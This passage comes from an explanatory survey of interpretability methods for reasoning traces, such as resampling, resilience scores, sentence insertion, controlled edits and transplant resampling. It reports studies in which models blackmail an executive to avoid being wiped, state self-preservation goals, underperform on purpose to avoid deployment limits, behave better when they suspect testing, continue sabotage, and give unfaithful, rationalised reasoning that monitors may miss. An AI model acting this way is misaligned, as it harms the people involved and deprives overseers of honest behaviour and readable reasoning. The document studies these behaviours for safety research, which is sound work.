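- replacing its activations with the average of those it produced in ten unrelated traces

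After each change, they forced five answers and counted how many were correct. In the vast majority of cases, none of the changes made a meaningful difference. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. (Five answers are also too few to reveal a small effect.)

They learned more by removing many steps from the same trace. They first dropped steps that gave away the answer and shortened the trace to the smallest prefix that still produced that answer. They then removed steps one after another, starting with those that seemed least influential. They kept a removal only if at least four of five forced answers were still correct and the model still assigned the remaining text a fairly high probability. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps in the prefix remained, depending on the model and the problem set. Removing steps in random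 order left 22% to 33%.

Most steps could therefore be removed together, but the model needed the remaining core. Deleting steps one at a time can miss this core. If two steps contain the same fact, deleting both may change the answer even though deleting either one alone does not.

### Measuring resilience

Macar and colleagues dealt with returning content by removing it repeatedly. Their resilience procedure works as follows:

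1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and sample a new continuation.
2. Compare every new sentence with the target, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and find the closest match.
3. If the match scores above a threshold, add one to the count, cut the text just before the matching sentence, and sample again from there.
4. Stop when no new sentence scores above the threshold, or when the count reaches a preset maximum.

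The final count is the sentence's resilience. Suppose the target is the sentence about zero. The first continuation begins with "0 counts as well", so the count becomes 1. The second starts with a division but mentions zero six sentences later, so the count becomes 2. The third, sampled from just before that later mention, doesn't mention zero at all, so the procedure stops with a resilience of 2.

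The expected count follows from the chance that the content returns. In the counting example, the model writes the sentence about zero 70% of the time, and half of the other runs bring up zero later. The content therefore returns in 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 85% of continuations. If this chance, ρ, were the same in every round and there were no maximum, the average resilience would be

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7

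The score rises steeply near certainty, from 4 when ρ is 80% to 19 when ρ is 95%. It also varies widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 6 in this example, so one run gives little information about a single sentence. Averages over many sentences of the same type are more reliable.

The procedure also provides the comparison group for the content-absent effect. In the blackmail study, ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every type of sentence, but plans were more important than other types when Macar and colleagues required a sentence's content to stay absent. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four rounds.

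### Weak points of the procedure

Like counterfactual importance, the procedure relies on embedding similarity, a crude test of meaning. If the test misses sentences that bring the idea back, the measured effect shrinks. If 20% of the rollouts classified as content-absent still took zero into account, and 70% of those reached 34, the share of the whole group reaching 34 would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%. The content-absent effect would fall from 0.80 to 0.68.

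Because the procedure searches the whole continuation, longer continuations are more likely to contain a false match. If an unrelated sentence has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, at least one false match will appear in 18% of continuations with 20 sentences and 63% of those with 100. Sentences near the start of a trace may therefore appear more resilient simply because more text follows them.

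The pseudocode also cuts at the closest match, which may not be the first. If sentence 5 mentions zero and sentence 9 mentions it again in words closer to the target, the next cut comes just before sentence 9. Sentence 5 stays in the prefix, so the count can stop while the idea is still in the trace. Checking the whole trace before computing the content-absent effect would catch this, but the resilience score would still be too low.

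Replacement sentences also differ from the original in more than one idea. "99 divided by 3 is 33" leaves out zero, but it also commits the model to division, so part of the measured effect may come from the new method. Each further round of resampling can introduce more differences. Nikankin and colleagues deleted steps instead, partly to avoid these uncontrolled changes.

Macar and colleagues don't discuss the selection problem described earlier, that runs which never mention an idea may be unusual in other ways too. An example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that after "99 divided by 3 is 33", half of the runs are careful and half are hasty:

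| Kind of run | Brings up zero | Reaches 34 if zero never comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 55% |
| Hasty | 10% | 5% |

Among the runs that never bring up zero, only one in ten is careful, so 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10% reach 34. The content-absent effect of 0.80 is calculated from this 10%. If something had prevented every run from bringing up zero, half would still be careful, 30% would reach 34, and the effect would be 0.60. The remaining 0.20 of the content-absent effect comes from selecting runs that are mostly hasty.

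Resampling again each time the sentence returns reduces this error, but limiting the number of draws brings some of it back. With at most ten draws per run, and the same chances each time, 35% of the careful runs would mention zero in all ten and drop out. About 25% of the remaining runs would reach 34, giving an effect of 0.65. A study should therefore report how many runs hit the limit, because those runs are likely to differ from the rest.

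Selecting only rollouts that contain nothing similar to the removed sentence can also produce an effect by itself. One of the plan sentences in the blackmail study is about emailing an executive to threaten to expose his affair. A model that sends such a threat will nearly always write something similar first, so the selected rollouts will contain little blackmail, whatever role the original sentence played. This probably explains part of why plans score high. It matters less for self-preservation, because a model can blackmail someone without writing that it wants to survive.

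### Inserting a sentence

Researchers insert a sentence to test whether adding an idea changes what the model does. Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which a model acts as an office assistant called Alex and learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe and replace it. The emails also reveal that the executive is having an affair, and the model can try to avoid replacement by threatening to expose the affair or by reporting it to others.

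Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as "But is that ethical?" and "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethics or consequences, suggested an alternative or a pause, or questioned the current approach. They came from four sources:

- the researchers, who wrote them by hand
- another model's traces
- the same model's traces, but from a different context
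- the model itself, which produced a batch of candidates at the insertion point, from which the researchers kept those with the intended meaning

The resampled sentences are on-policy, meaning the model could plausibly have written them at that point. The researchers treat the others as off-policy. They inserted the sentences at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace, and found similar results at random positions.

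Off-policy sentences barely changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behavior entirely. The researchers also classified what happened right around each insertion, using the 128 characters on either side. The table gives the share of insertions that the model ignored, including in a similar test on mathematics problems:

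| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. But resampled sentences changed the model's plan only slightly more often, in 67% of cases compared with 62% to 65% for off-policy ones. Most of the difference came from cases where the model acknowledged the sentence and then carried on as before.

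Inserting a sentence can change the model's plan without improving it. In one trace, the model had just noted that only the executive could start the wipe. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", it considered using his affair to get him removed. Such changes help explain why off-policy sentences often redirected the next few words but had little effect on the final rates. The model may also have returned to its original plan after the 128 characters.

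In mathematics, the order reversed, and the model ignored resampled sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. But when they scored the size of the local effect from 0 to 5, resampled sentences averaged 3.84 and the others 3.49 to 3.59. The advantage of on-policy text therefore depends on the task and the measure.

### Whether selecting by meaning favors receptive contexts

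At a single prefix, only the random draw determines which candidate sentence the model writes, so choosing resampled sentences by their meaning doesn't favor moments when the model was already likely to change course. In principle, it could do so across different prefixes.

Across prefixes, it can be a serious problem. Suppose a study covers two kinds of prefix in equal numbers, and a sentence expressing doubt has the same effect whether a person or the model wrote it:

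| Kind of prefix | Chance that the model writes a doubt | Blackmail without a doubt | Blackmail after a doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Settled | 1% | 95% | 90% |

If a researcher inserts a handwritten doubt at every prefix, the average reduction is (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5 points. Resampling with 20 candidates per prefix produces a doubt at nearly every undecided prefix but at only 18% of the settled ones, so the average reduction across prefixes with a usable candidate is about 35 points. Resampled doubts therefore appear much more effective than handwritten ones, even though both have the same effect at any given prefix.

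The remedy is to compare the sources only at prefixes where all of them provide a sentence, and to report how often resampling found none. Even then, the sentences may differ in how well they fit the trace. In one blackmail trace, the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", which responds to the specific idea before it, while a handwritten "I'm not sure" is vaguer. Macar and colleagues also had an agent compose sentences using the model's token probabilities, but these were still less effective than resampled ones, possibly because a sentence can be probable word by word and still fit the argument less well.

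Resampling also can't provide a sentence that the model would almost never write. Inserting an ethical reminder off-policy directly tests whether it would stop a model that has settled on blackmail. A small effect is a meaningful result about that reminder, but it doesn't show that ethical reasoning is unimportant when the model produces it by itself.

### Controlled edits and the true-thinking score

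A controlled edit changes only one detail. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used such edits to separate "true-thinking" steps, which affect the model's answer, from "decorative" steps, which barely affect it. They added a random offset between −3 and 3 to the numbers in a step, and deleted steps that contained no numbers.

They tested each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Each time, they cut the trace after the step, added "The final result is", and read off the probability of the answer *y* that the model gives after its full trace. If *C* is the earlier text, *s* is the step, and *C′* and *s′* are the altered versions, then

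necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

true-thinking score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

For example, these could be the probabilities of 34 after a step that adds one to 33 (the numbers are invented):

| | Original step | Altered step |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Altered context | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The step's necessity is only 0.10, because the earlier text also supports 34. With that support damaged, the step raises the probability by 0.55, so its score is (0.10 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.325. An ordinary deletion would have found only the small effect. Damaging the earlier support shows that the model can use this step, which addresses the redundancy that made single-step edits fail.

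Most steps scored very low. Steps from a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek's R1 averaged about 0.03 on AIME problems, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. By this threshold, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on MATH were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps looked like careful checks of earlier work.

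Two further experiments support the score. Removing the half of the steps with the lowest scores preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy on MATH, while removing high-scoring steps quickly damaged it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces that they had shortened this way. Its responses to MATH problems shrank from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (This is a reduction of one third. The 66% reduction reported in the paper appears to be the share of tokens that remained.)

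The score still can't establish that a step is "decorative," because it relies on forced answers and so undervalues steps whose benefit comes later. Zhao and colleagues found that scores were higher on average later in traces, as we would expect from this bias.

A low score can also mean that the model detected an altered number as an error. In one reported example, the alteration turned a correct trigonometric check into equations that plainly don't follow from each other, and the model's confidence in its answer hardly changed. The original check may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have discounted the altered check because it was nonsense. Comparing several kinds of edit, including plausible errors, would help distinguish these explanations.

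Different types of step are also hard to compare, because the method alters steps that contain numbers but deletes steps that don't. Changing a digit in a calculation is a different intervention from deleting a plan. The altered context also keeps all the earlier sentences that contain no numbers.

Controlled edits can answer some questions that resampling can't. If a model writes the same calculation in every rollout, a researcher can still change the result and see whether the model uses the new number. Edits can also isolate one detail or disrupt several supporting steps at once. The edited text is often off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write it, so these tests show how a model uses its text under unusual conditions. Resampling is better for finding which steps matter in the model's ordinary reasoning.

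### Whether models notice the edits

A model that notices an edit to its reasoning may respond to the editing itself. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models notice such edits. They altered half of the traces, warned the models about possible changes, and asked whether each trace had changed. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Even when they deleted the second half of a trace, most results on two sets of multiple-choice questions were not significantly better than chance. Without a warning, accuracy stayed at chance.

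The models detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own, so they seem to have relied on general signs that something was odd rather than on special knowledge of their own style. When Napa and colleagues told the models that a trace contained a change and asked where it was, the models found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but found a deleted or paraphrased step in less than 10%. In a separate test, detection fell well below chance when the rainforest sentence was replaced with one that was on topic but didn't follow from the text.

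For the models tested, these results are reassuring about subtle edits, but they have limits. An accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points on the two multiple-choice sets, which had about 200 questions each, and about 18 points on the 30 AIME problems. Napa and colleagues also couldn't test the leading commercial models, which they expect to be better at the task.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, did test some commercial models, using simple preferences such as indie games or blockbuster games. They kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings, then inserted text that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the researchers had placed them, and it never disowned its own text. With prompts designed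 to bring out the ability more strongly, it identified 95% of insertions in its reasoning. (The researchers placed this reasoning in the visible response, because the model's interface didn't let them edit its private trace.)

A model can also resist an edit without identifying it. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the preference expressed in the inserted reasoning in 49% of cases, but in about half of those it still described the inserted text as its own. Across models, how well they identified insertions was almost unrelated to how often they resisted them. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to identify an insertion, while an unfamiliar preference mainly made them more likely to resist it. Matching the model's style may therefore hide an edit without making the model follow it.

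In scenarios like the one in the blackmail study, the content may be a clue to the model that it didn't write the text. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts in which it appeared to have behaved harmfully, it disowned 88% of them. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that the model had actually written, so some of this may reflect a general tendency to disown bad behavior.

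A null result after an insertion can mean that the idea has no influence, or that the model later returned to its usual answer. A useful control replaces an existing sentence with a paraphrase at the same position. If the paraphrase changes the answers about as much as the edit of interest, the effect probably comes from disturbing the text. Another control inserts a sentence that should clearly change the answer, such as a correction of a decisive error. If the answer still doesn't change, the experiment has little power to detect the influence of other sentences.

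## Testing whether a stated or hidden reason drives the decision

Resampling measures how much a sentence in a trace affects the model's answer. Separate evidence is needed to show that the sentence is faithful, meaning that it truthfully reports why the model gave that answer. A sentence can change the answer without being faithful, and a faithful sentence can have no effect.

A sentence in a reasoning trace can correctly report what drove the answer without affecting the answer itself. Du and colleagues showed a small Qwen3 model a forum post and added that an expert thought the post's author was not in the wrong (answer B). The model wrote that the expert thought so and that the answer "would be B". This was accurate, since the model reached the opposite answer when the prompt didn't mention the expert. But the sentence about the expert had no measurable effect, because almost every rollout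 ended in B even when resampled from the start of the trace.

When a prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer is B, the model may argue for B without mentioning the professor. The argument can still influence the answer, because the same model often chooses B when given the argument without the professor's opinion. But the model made the argument because of that opinion.

### Stated self-preservation

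In the office blackmail scenario, models write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" that have little measurable effect on the blackmail rate, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Macar and colleagues tested this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, a Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 100 rollouts per sentence. The self-preservation content was easy to remove, and its content-absent effect, a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, was no more than sampling noise could produce. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of this size corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points. Inserting self-preservation sentences also left the blackmail rate almost unchanged, whether or not the model had written them itself.

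The labeling rules make this result somewhat stronger. The labeling model had to put any plan that emphasized survival in the self-preservation category. The category's average effect was still tiny, even though it contained some plans as well as general declarations.

The result suggests that these models did not need to write that they wanted to survive in order to blackmail someone, so training them not to write it would probably not prevent much blackmail. Macar and colleagues think these sentences are more like rationalizations after the fact than causes.

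They are more careful about the motive itself. They call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether current models act to preserve themselves, because their method doesn't look inside the network. They still consider it informative, since a model that reasons through a complex situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them later. This argument is weaker for self-preservation than for a long calculation, because the prompt already contains emails announcing that the model will be wiped at 5 p.m. and an instruction to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Every rollout starts from that prompt, so the model can still respond to the threat even if resampling removes the sentence about survival.

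### When the motive is not written down

Researchers need a model whose motive they already know to measure how much that motive can affect its output without appearing in the text. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, a research post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Other researchers had trained it on documents claiming that people who test AI models prefer Python code with type hints, which are optional notes about what kind of data a program handles. The model used type hints about 70% of the time when the prompt said it was being tested, and 12% of the time when the prompt said it was in ordinary use.

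Nearly all of the extra type hints came in responses where the model had written that it was being tested. To check whether this statement caused the type hints, the post's author resampled these responses until the statement no longer appeared, up to 20 times. The model still used type hints about half the time, compared with the usual rate of about 10%.

When the prompt told the model to write code immediately without reasoning, the rate of type hints was about 25%. Traces without the statement therefore led to more type hints than no reasoning did. The post suggests that some of the influence came from other sentences. For example, a model that has recognized a test might write about professional coding standards without mentioning the test.

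The prompts in this experiment stated outright that the model was being tested, and small changes in wording greatly altered the results. How much of the behavior remains when the reasoning doesn't mention testing also varies between models. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning of a similar Nemotron model and a smaller Qwen3.5 model. The difference in type hint use between test prompts and ordinary prompts was then 7 percentage points in the Nemotron model and 65 points in the Qwen3.5 model.

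A content-absent effect measures what a sentence contributes, which can be much less than what the motive contributes. A researcher can test the motive by changing the situation that gives rise to it. *Why Did My Model Do That?* does this for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in a scenario where the model sometimes reports its company's surveillance work to outsiders. Removing the ethically troubling content from the scenario lowered the rate of whistleblowing from 65% to 35%. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible motives together. Some motives had a visible effect only after the researchers had removed stronger ones, much as deleting one sentence may have no visible effect when another contains the same idea.

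Changing the scenario to test a motive can mislead, because an edit to the prompt may change more than that motive. *Why Did My Model Do That?* examines OpenAI's o3, which sometimes answers badly on purpose when the instructions say that a high score will prevent its deployment. Edits that made the instructions less confusing stopped this, and the researchers first concluded that o3 had misunderstood what the user wanted. A critic replied in the discussion that some combination of edits can probably make almost any bad behavior disappear. The critic also had data showing that o3 answered badly on purpose when a high score would affect its deployment or capabilities, but not when the score had unrelated consequences. The researchers agreed that they had overstated their conclusion.

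### Stated suspicion of being tested

If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on joint work with OpenAI, describes a training run in which the share of responses showing this suspicion rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) tested whether a model acts differently because it writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. They chose 55 harmful requests from the FORTRESS safety benchmark that often made Qwen3-32B suspect a test, and sampled 500 responses to each. The model refused 35% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 43% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it wrote that the user was testing its limits.

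These figures could reflect differences between the requests, since an obviously dangerous one may lead to both a refusal and a comment about limits. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore took one trace without such a suspicion for each of 52 requests, replaced a sentence with a suspicion, and sampled 50 continuations. They tried 11 suspicions and compared each with the neutral "The user is testing me." All six about limits raised the refusal rate, by 1 to 13 points, and four of the five about abilities lowered it, by 2 to 10 points. (The figures and the discussion show that this rate is refusal, although the results section calls it compliance.) In the main comparison, the refusal rate was 22 points higher after a sentence about the model's ability to refuse than after one about following complex instructions.

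So the content of a written suspicion can change the decision. Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge that the baseline sentence also mentions a test, so these numbers don't measure how the model would have behaved with no suspicion. A sentence about following complex instructions may also encourage the model to follow them, whether or not it believes it is being tested.

They also tried the more natural comparison, between rollouts started just before and just after a suspicion that the model had written itself. This failed because the model wrote the same kind of suspicion again in 66% of the rollouts started before the sentence. If a suspicion raised refusals by 30 points wherever it appeared, the comparison would show only about 0.34 × 30 = 10 points. Removing the content repeatedly, as in the blackmail study, would avoid this problem. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, an earlier study of Kimi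 K2.5 did find that the sentence itself changed the model's behavior.

Chance may largely determine whether a particular trace mentions the suspicion. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri calculated how likely Kimi K2.5 was to write "The user might be testing" after each sentence of a trace, and used the highest value as the trace's score. Whether the trace itself stated a suspicion explained only 0.4% of the variation in scores, while whether the prompt led to a stated suspicion in any of 100 attempts explained 24.9%. A trace that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model was not inclined to suspect one.

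Anthropic has studied this question by steering, which means shifting a model's activations in a chosen direction. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing one direction associated with testing moderately increased misaligned behavior and made the model mention tests less often. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects. This is evidence that recognizing tests improved the model's behavior, but it doesn't show whether the written sentences mattered, because steering changed both the text and the model's internal state.

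Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to model internals for this kind of test, because models may recognize that they are being tested without writing it down. OpenAI similarly warns that models' reasoning about oversight may not stay readable in their traces during training.

UK AISI uses a method closer to prefix resampling in its continuation evaluations, which test whether a model continues sabotage that is already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 0%. These rates measure how often each model continues the sabotage from a given starting point, but they don't identify its reason for doing so.

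### Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint

The usual test for hidden reasons puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning trace mentions it. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* explains that models switch to the hinted answer more often than to the other options, so the hint must have influenced the answer in some cases. The test can show that a trace left out an influence, but not how the influence reached the answer.

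Macar and colleagues developed *transplant resampling* to trace that path. They used a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek's R1 and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The hinted answer was always wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. Answer each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and keep questions where the hint raises the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. This left 40 questions.
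2. For each question, choose one trace that gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
3. Cut the trace after sentence *i*.
4. Put those *i* sentences after the same question in a prompt that has no hint.
5. Sample 100 rollouts and count how many give the hinted answer. Repeat this for every *i*.

The hint can affect these rollouts only through the sentences already written. This makes the procedure a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate stage. An invented example shows what it can reveal. Suppose the hint raises the share of hinted answers from 30% to 60%, and a researcher averages over hinted traces picked at random:

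| Sentences kept from the hinted trace | Hinted answer, no hint in the prompt | Hinted answer, hint still in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% |
| First quarter | 38% | 60% |
| First half | 46% | 60% |
| All | 60% | 60% |

The first half of the text accounts for 16 points of the hint's 30-point effect. The other 14 come from the effect the hint would still have on the rest of the reasoning. The last row is much less informative because a complete trace nearly states its answer.

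In the real data, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the trace, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint slightly shifts many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and that these shifts add up. They call this "nudged reasoning". For example, the token "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

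Choosing only traces that end in the hinted answer weakens this evidence. If the model picks B 30% of the time without a hint, then for a trace that ends in B by chance, the share of resampled answers that are B will also climb from 30% to nearly 100%. The curve should therefore rise with or without a hint. A good control would compare the hinted traces' curves with those of unhinted traces that end in the same wrong answer. The gradual shape is more informative than the rise itself, although 100 rollouts per prefix can't reliably detect individual jumps smaller than about 20 points.

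### Nudging or rationalization

Alternatively, the model may settle on the professor's answer at once and then write an argument to justify it. Much of the evidence fits both accounts. A one-sided argument for B could gradually shift a model that hasn't seen the hint toward B, even if the model that wrote the argument had chosen B from the start. A model that had already chosen B would also be less likely to write "Wait".

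Macar and colleagues point out that more than 80% of the time, hints don't change the model's answer, which suggests that the model is still reasoning about the question. But they studied the questions where hints did change the answer, and the model may treat those differently. They accept that their results partly reflect rationalization, since the hint leads the model to produce arguments for the hinted answer.

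The share of hinted answers at the start of the reasoning, with the hint in the prompt, helps to distinguish nudging from rationalization. If the share is 45%, the model has not settled on the answer, and nudging is the better description. If it is 99%, the answer is nearly certain before the model writes anything, and rationalization is more plausible, especially if the model gives the same answer when forced to answer at that point. One dataset could easily contain both kinds of case, since the rule for choosing questions required a rise of only 10 points.

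If nudging is common, traces are harder to monitor. People monitoring them might find no false sentence to flag, because each step is reasonable by itself and the bias is in which steps the model includes.

### How a name changes a hiring decision

In the job-application study, Macar and colleagues looked for this kind of bias without adding a hint. The versions of each résumé for a mid-level IT job differed only in the name and email address, and the names suggested a Black or White man or woman. The researchers replaced names and pronouns with neutral words before clustering similar sentences.

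One of the most influential clusters contained sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." They raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because they put the focus on the interview, which is a lower bar than a job. Noting that one candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points. Of the traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no", 99% ended in a rejection, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

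Smaller effects are less certain. Each résumé had 2,000 traces, so the estimated effect of a sentence that appears once in every trace has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Macar and colleagues say that remarks about a candidate being overqualified were among the strongest reasons for rejection. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance by 2.7 points for one résumé, but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. These increases may be noise, or the word "maybe" may make the sentence milder than what the model usually writes at that point.

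The researchers then compared traces for Black women and White men, the two groups with the largest difference in interview rates. Clusters that appeared more often for Black women tended to raise the chance of an interview (r = .25, p = .004). For six of the eight résumés, for instance, the model wrote the sentence about whether to interview roughly 7% to 28% more often for the Black woman. The sentence doesn't mention race or sex, but both can influence the decision through differences like this.

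A correlation of .25 is weak and accounts for about 6% of the variation between clusters. The p-value is also probably too small. It matches a calculation that treats 128 clusters, 16 per résumé, as independent, but some clusters from different résumés contain nearly the same sentence.

To estimate how much of the group difference passed through the text, Macar and colleagues used a regression for each résumé:

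decision = a + c′ × group + b₁m₁ + … + b₁₆m₁₆

The decision is 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection, the group is 1 for the Black woman and 0 for the White man, and each m is 1 if the trace contains a sentence from its cluster. If c is the total difference between the groups and c′ is the difference that remains after accounting for the sentences, the share that passes through the sentences is (c − c′)/c. With c = 8 points and c′ = 1.8 points, the share is 6.2/8 = 77.5%, which was the average in the study. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

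The 77.5% can be read as a causal share only if nothing else influences both which sentences appear and what the model decides. The researchers chose the names, so the comparison between groups is sound, but they didn't control the sentences. Earlier text influences both the later sentences and the decision. If that text has made the model less favorable to a candidate, the model will write more criticism and be more likely to reject the candidate, even if the criticism itself has no effect.

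Sentences that announce the decision cause a similar problem. A cluster containing "Therefore, the answer is no" would account for almost all of the difference between groups without explaining any of it. The regression also assumes that each cluster has the same effect for both groups and that the effects of different clusters can be added together. The percentage becomes unstable when the total difference is small, so an average over eight résumés can depend heavily on one or two.

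Macar and colleagues note that this regression doesn't use resampling. Resampling could provide a check on its results. If a sentence raises the chance of an interview by 5 percentage points and is 10 percentage points more common in one group's traces, it contributes about 0.5 points to the difference between the groups. Summing these contributions would avoid crediting sentences that only announce a decision, but it would still assume that the effects are additive.

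### What a flat value curve can prove

In the test with the expert's opinion, Du and colleagues used 100 forum posts whose writers most readers thought were in the wrong. Adding the opinion raised the share of answers agreeing with the expert from 37% to 95%. They sampled one trace per prompt and looked for consequential steps.

| | Without the expert's opinion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one consequential step | 58% | 15% |
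| Share of all steps that are consequential | 5.0% | 1.4% |

Most traces had a nearly flat value curve when the prompt included the expert's opinion. Du and colleagues conclude that the opinion often makes the reasoning close to deterministic.

A flat curve near 100% shows that the answer was predictable before the model began to reason, and that no step detectably changed how predictable it was. It doesn't prove that the model could have answered without reasoning, and it doesn't rule out small effects from individual steps.

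A flat curve doesn't show that a trace is unfaithful. The trace that credited the expert had a flat curve but was accurate, and it would count as faithful by the usual standard for hint tests because the model followed the hint and the trace mentioned it. A rising curve doesn't prove faithfulness either, since the traces that Macar and colleagues moved to new prompts had rising curves and never mentioned the professor.

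The curve also depends on the prompt. If a researcher moved one of Du and colleagues' flat traces to a prompt without the expert's opinion, the curve might start at 37% and climb as the arguments accumulated. The same sentences would have a clear effect because the prompt would no longer determine the answer by itself.

Value curves can reveal influences that an ordinary hint test misses. For 37 of the 100 posts, the model agreed with the expert even when the prompt left out the expert's opinion, so a test that only checks whether adding the opinion changes the answer would find no influence. But consequential steps became much rarer in these traces too when the opinion was added, which suggests that the opinion settled the answer earlier. For the five posts where the model disagreed with the expert despite seeing the opinion, the traces had about as many consequential steps with the opinion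 as without it. The model may have ignored the expert in those cases, though Du and colleagues caution that five posts are too few to tell.

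## Finding important steps without resampling

At 100 rollouts per sentence, resampling one trace of 144 sentences takes 14,400 rollouts. That is feasible for a study of twenty traces, but not for checking every trace a model writes in a day. Researchers have therefore looked in the text and in the model's activations, attention and weights for signs of an important step that take less compute to find. These signs vary a lot in how closely they agree with rollouts, and nobody has checked the agreement for some of them.

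### Reading the text

The simplest approach is to ask a language model which steps matter. Du and colleagues gave four Qwen models the question, the reference answer, the whole response and one step from it, and asked each model to estimate the step's advantage towards the response's own answer as a number from −1 to 1.

Only about 2% of the steps were consequential according to the rollouts, so a judge that flagged nothing would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore scored the judges by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. The curve plots precision against recall as one moves down the list of steps, sorted by the judge's score. If two of ten steps are consequential and the judge ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at rank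 one and 2/4 at rank four, which gives an area of about (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about 0.02 here, the share of steps that are consequential.

Even an excellent judge would score below 1, because the labels come from rollouts and contain errors. Du and colleagues therefore calculated a noise ceiling by splitting the 50 rollouts at each prefix into halves and testing how well the advantages estimated from one half predicted the labels from the other. The ceiling was about 0.6, which is roughly the score of a resampling study with 25 rollouts per prefix. A judge could exceed it, since one that knew the true advantages would have no sampling error of its own.

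The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling, and the smallest judge did no better than chance. Du and colleagues also had the judges estimate the value at each prefix, then subtracted neighboring estimates. This method did no better than chance for any judge, probably because the errors in the two estimates are much larger than the true difference in value.

Training on rollouts helped much more. Du and colleagues turned the same four models into critics, which output a number instead of a written reply, and trained them to predict the values that the rollouts had produced. These are the results for new responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking off:

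| Responses | Area, critics | Area, ceiling | Precision in top 0.5% of steps, critics | Precision, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–16% | 72% |

For incorrect responses, the critics' most confident choices are nearly as good as the ceiling allows, but they include only a small share of the consequential steps. If 200 of 10,000 steps are consequential, flagging the top 0.5% selects 50 steps, of which about 28 are consequential, and misses the other 172 or so. This is good enough for collecting examples, but not for concluding that a trace has no important steps.

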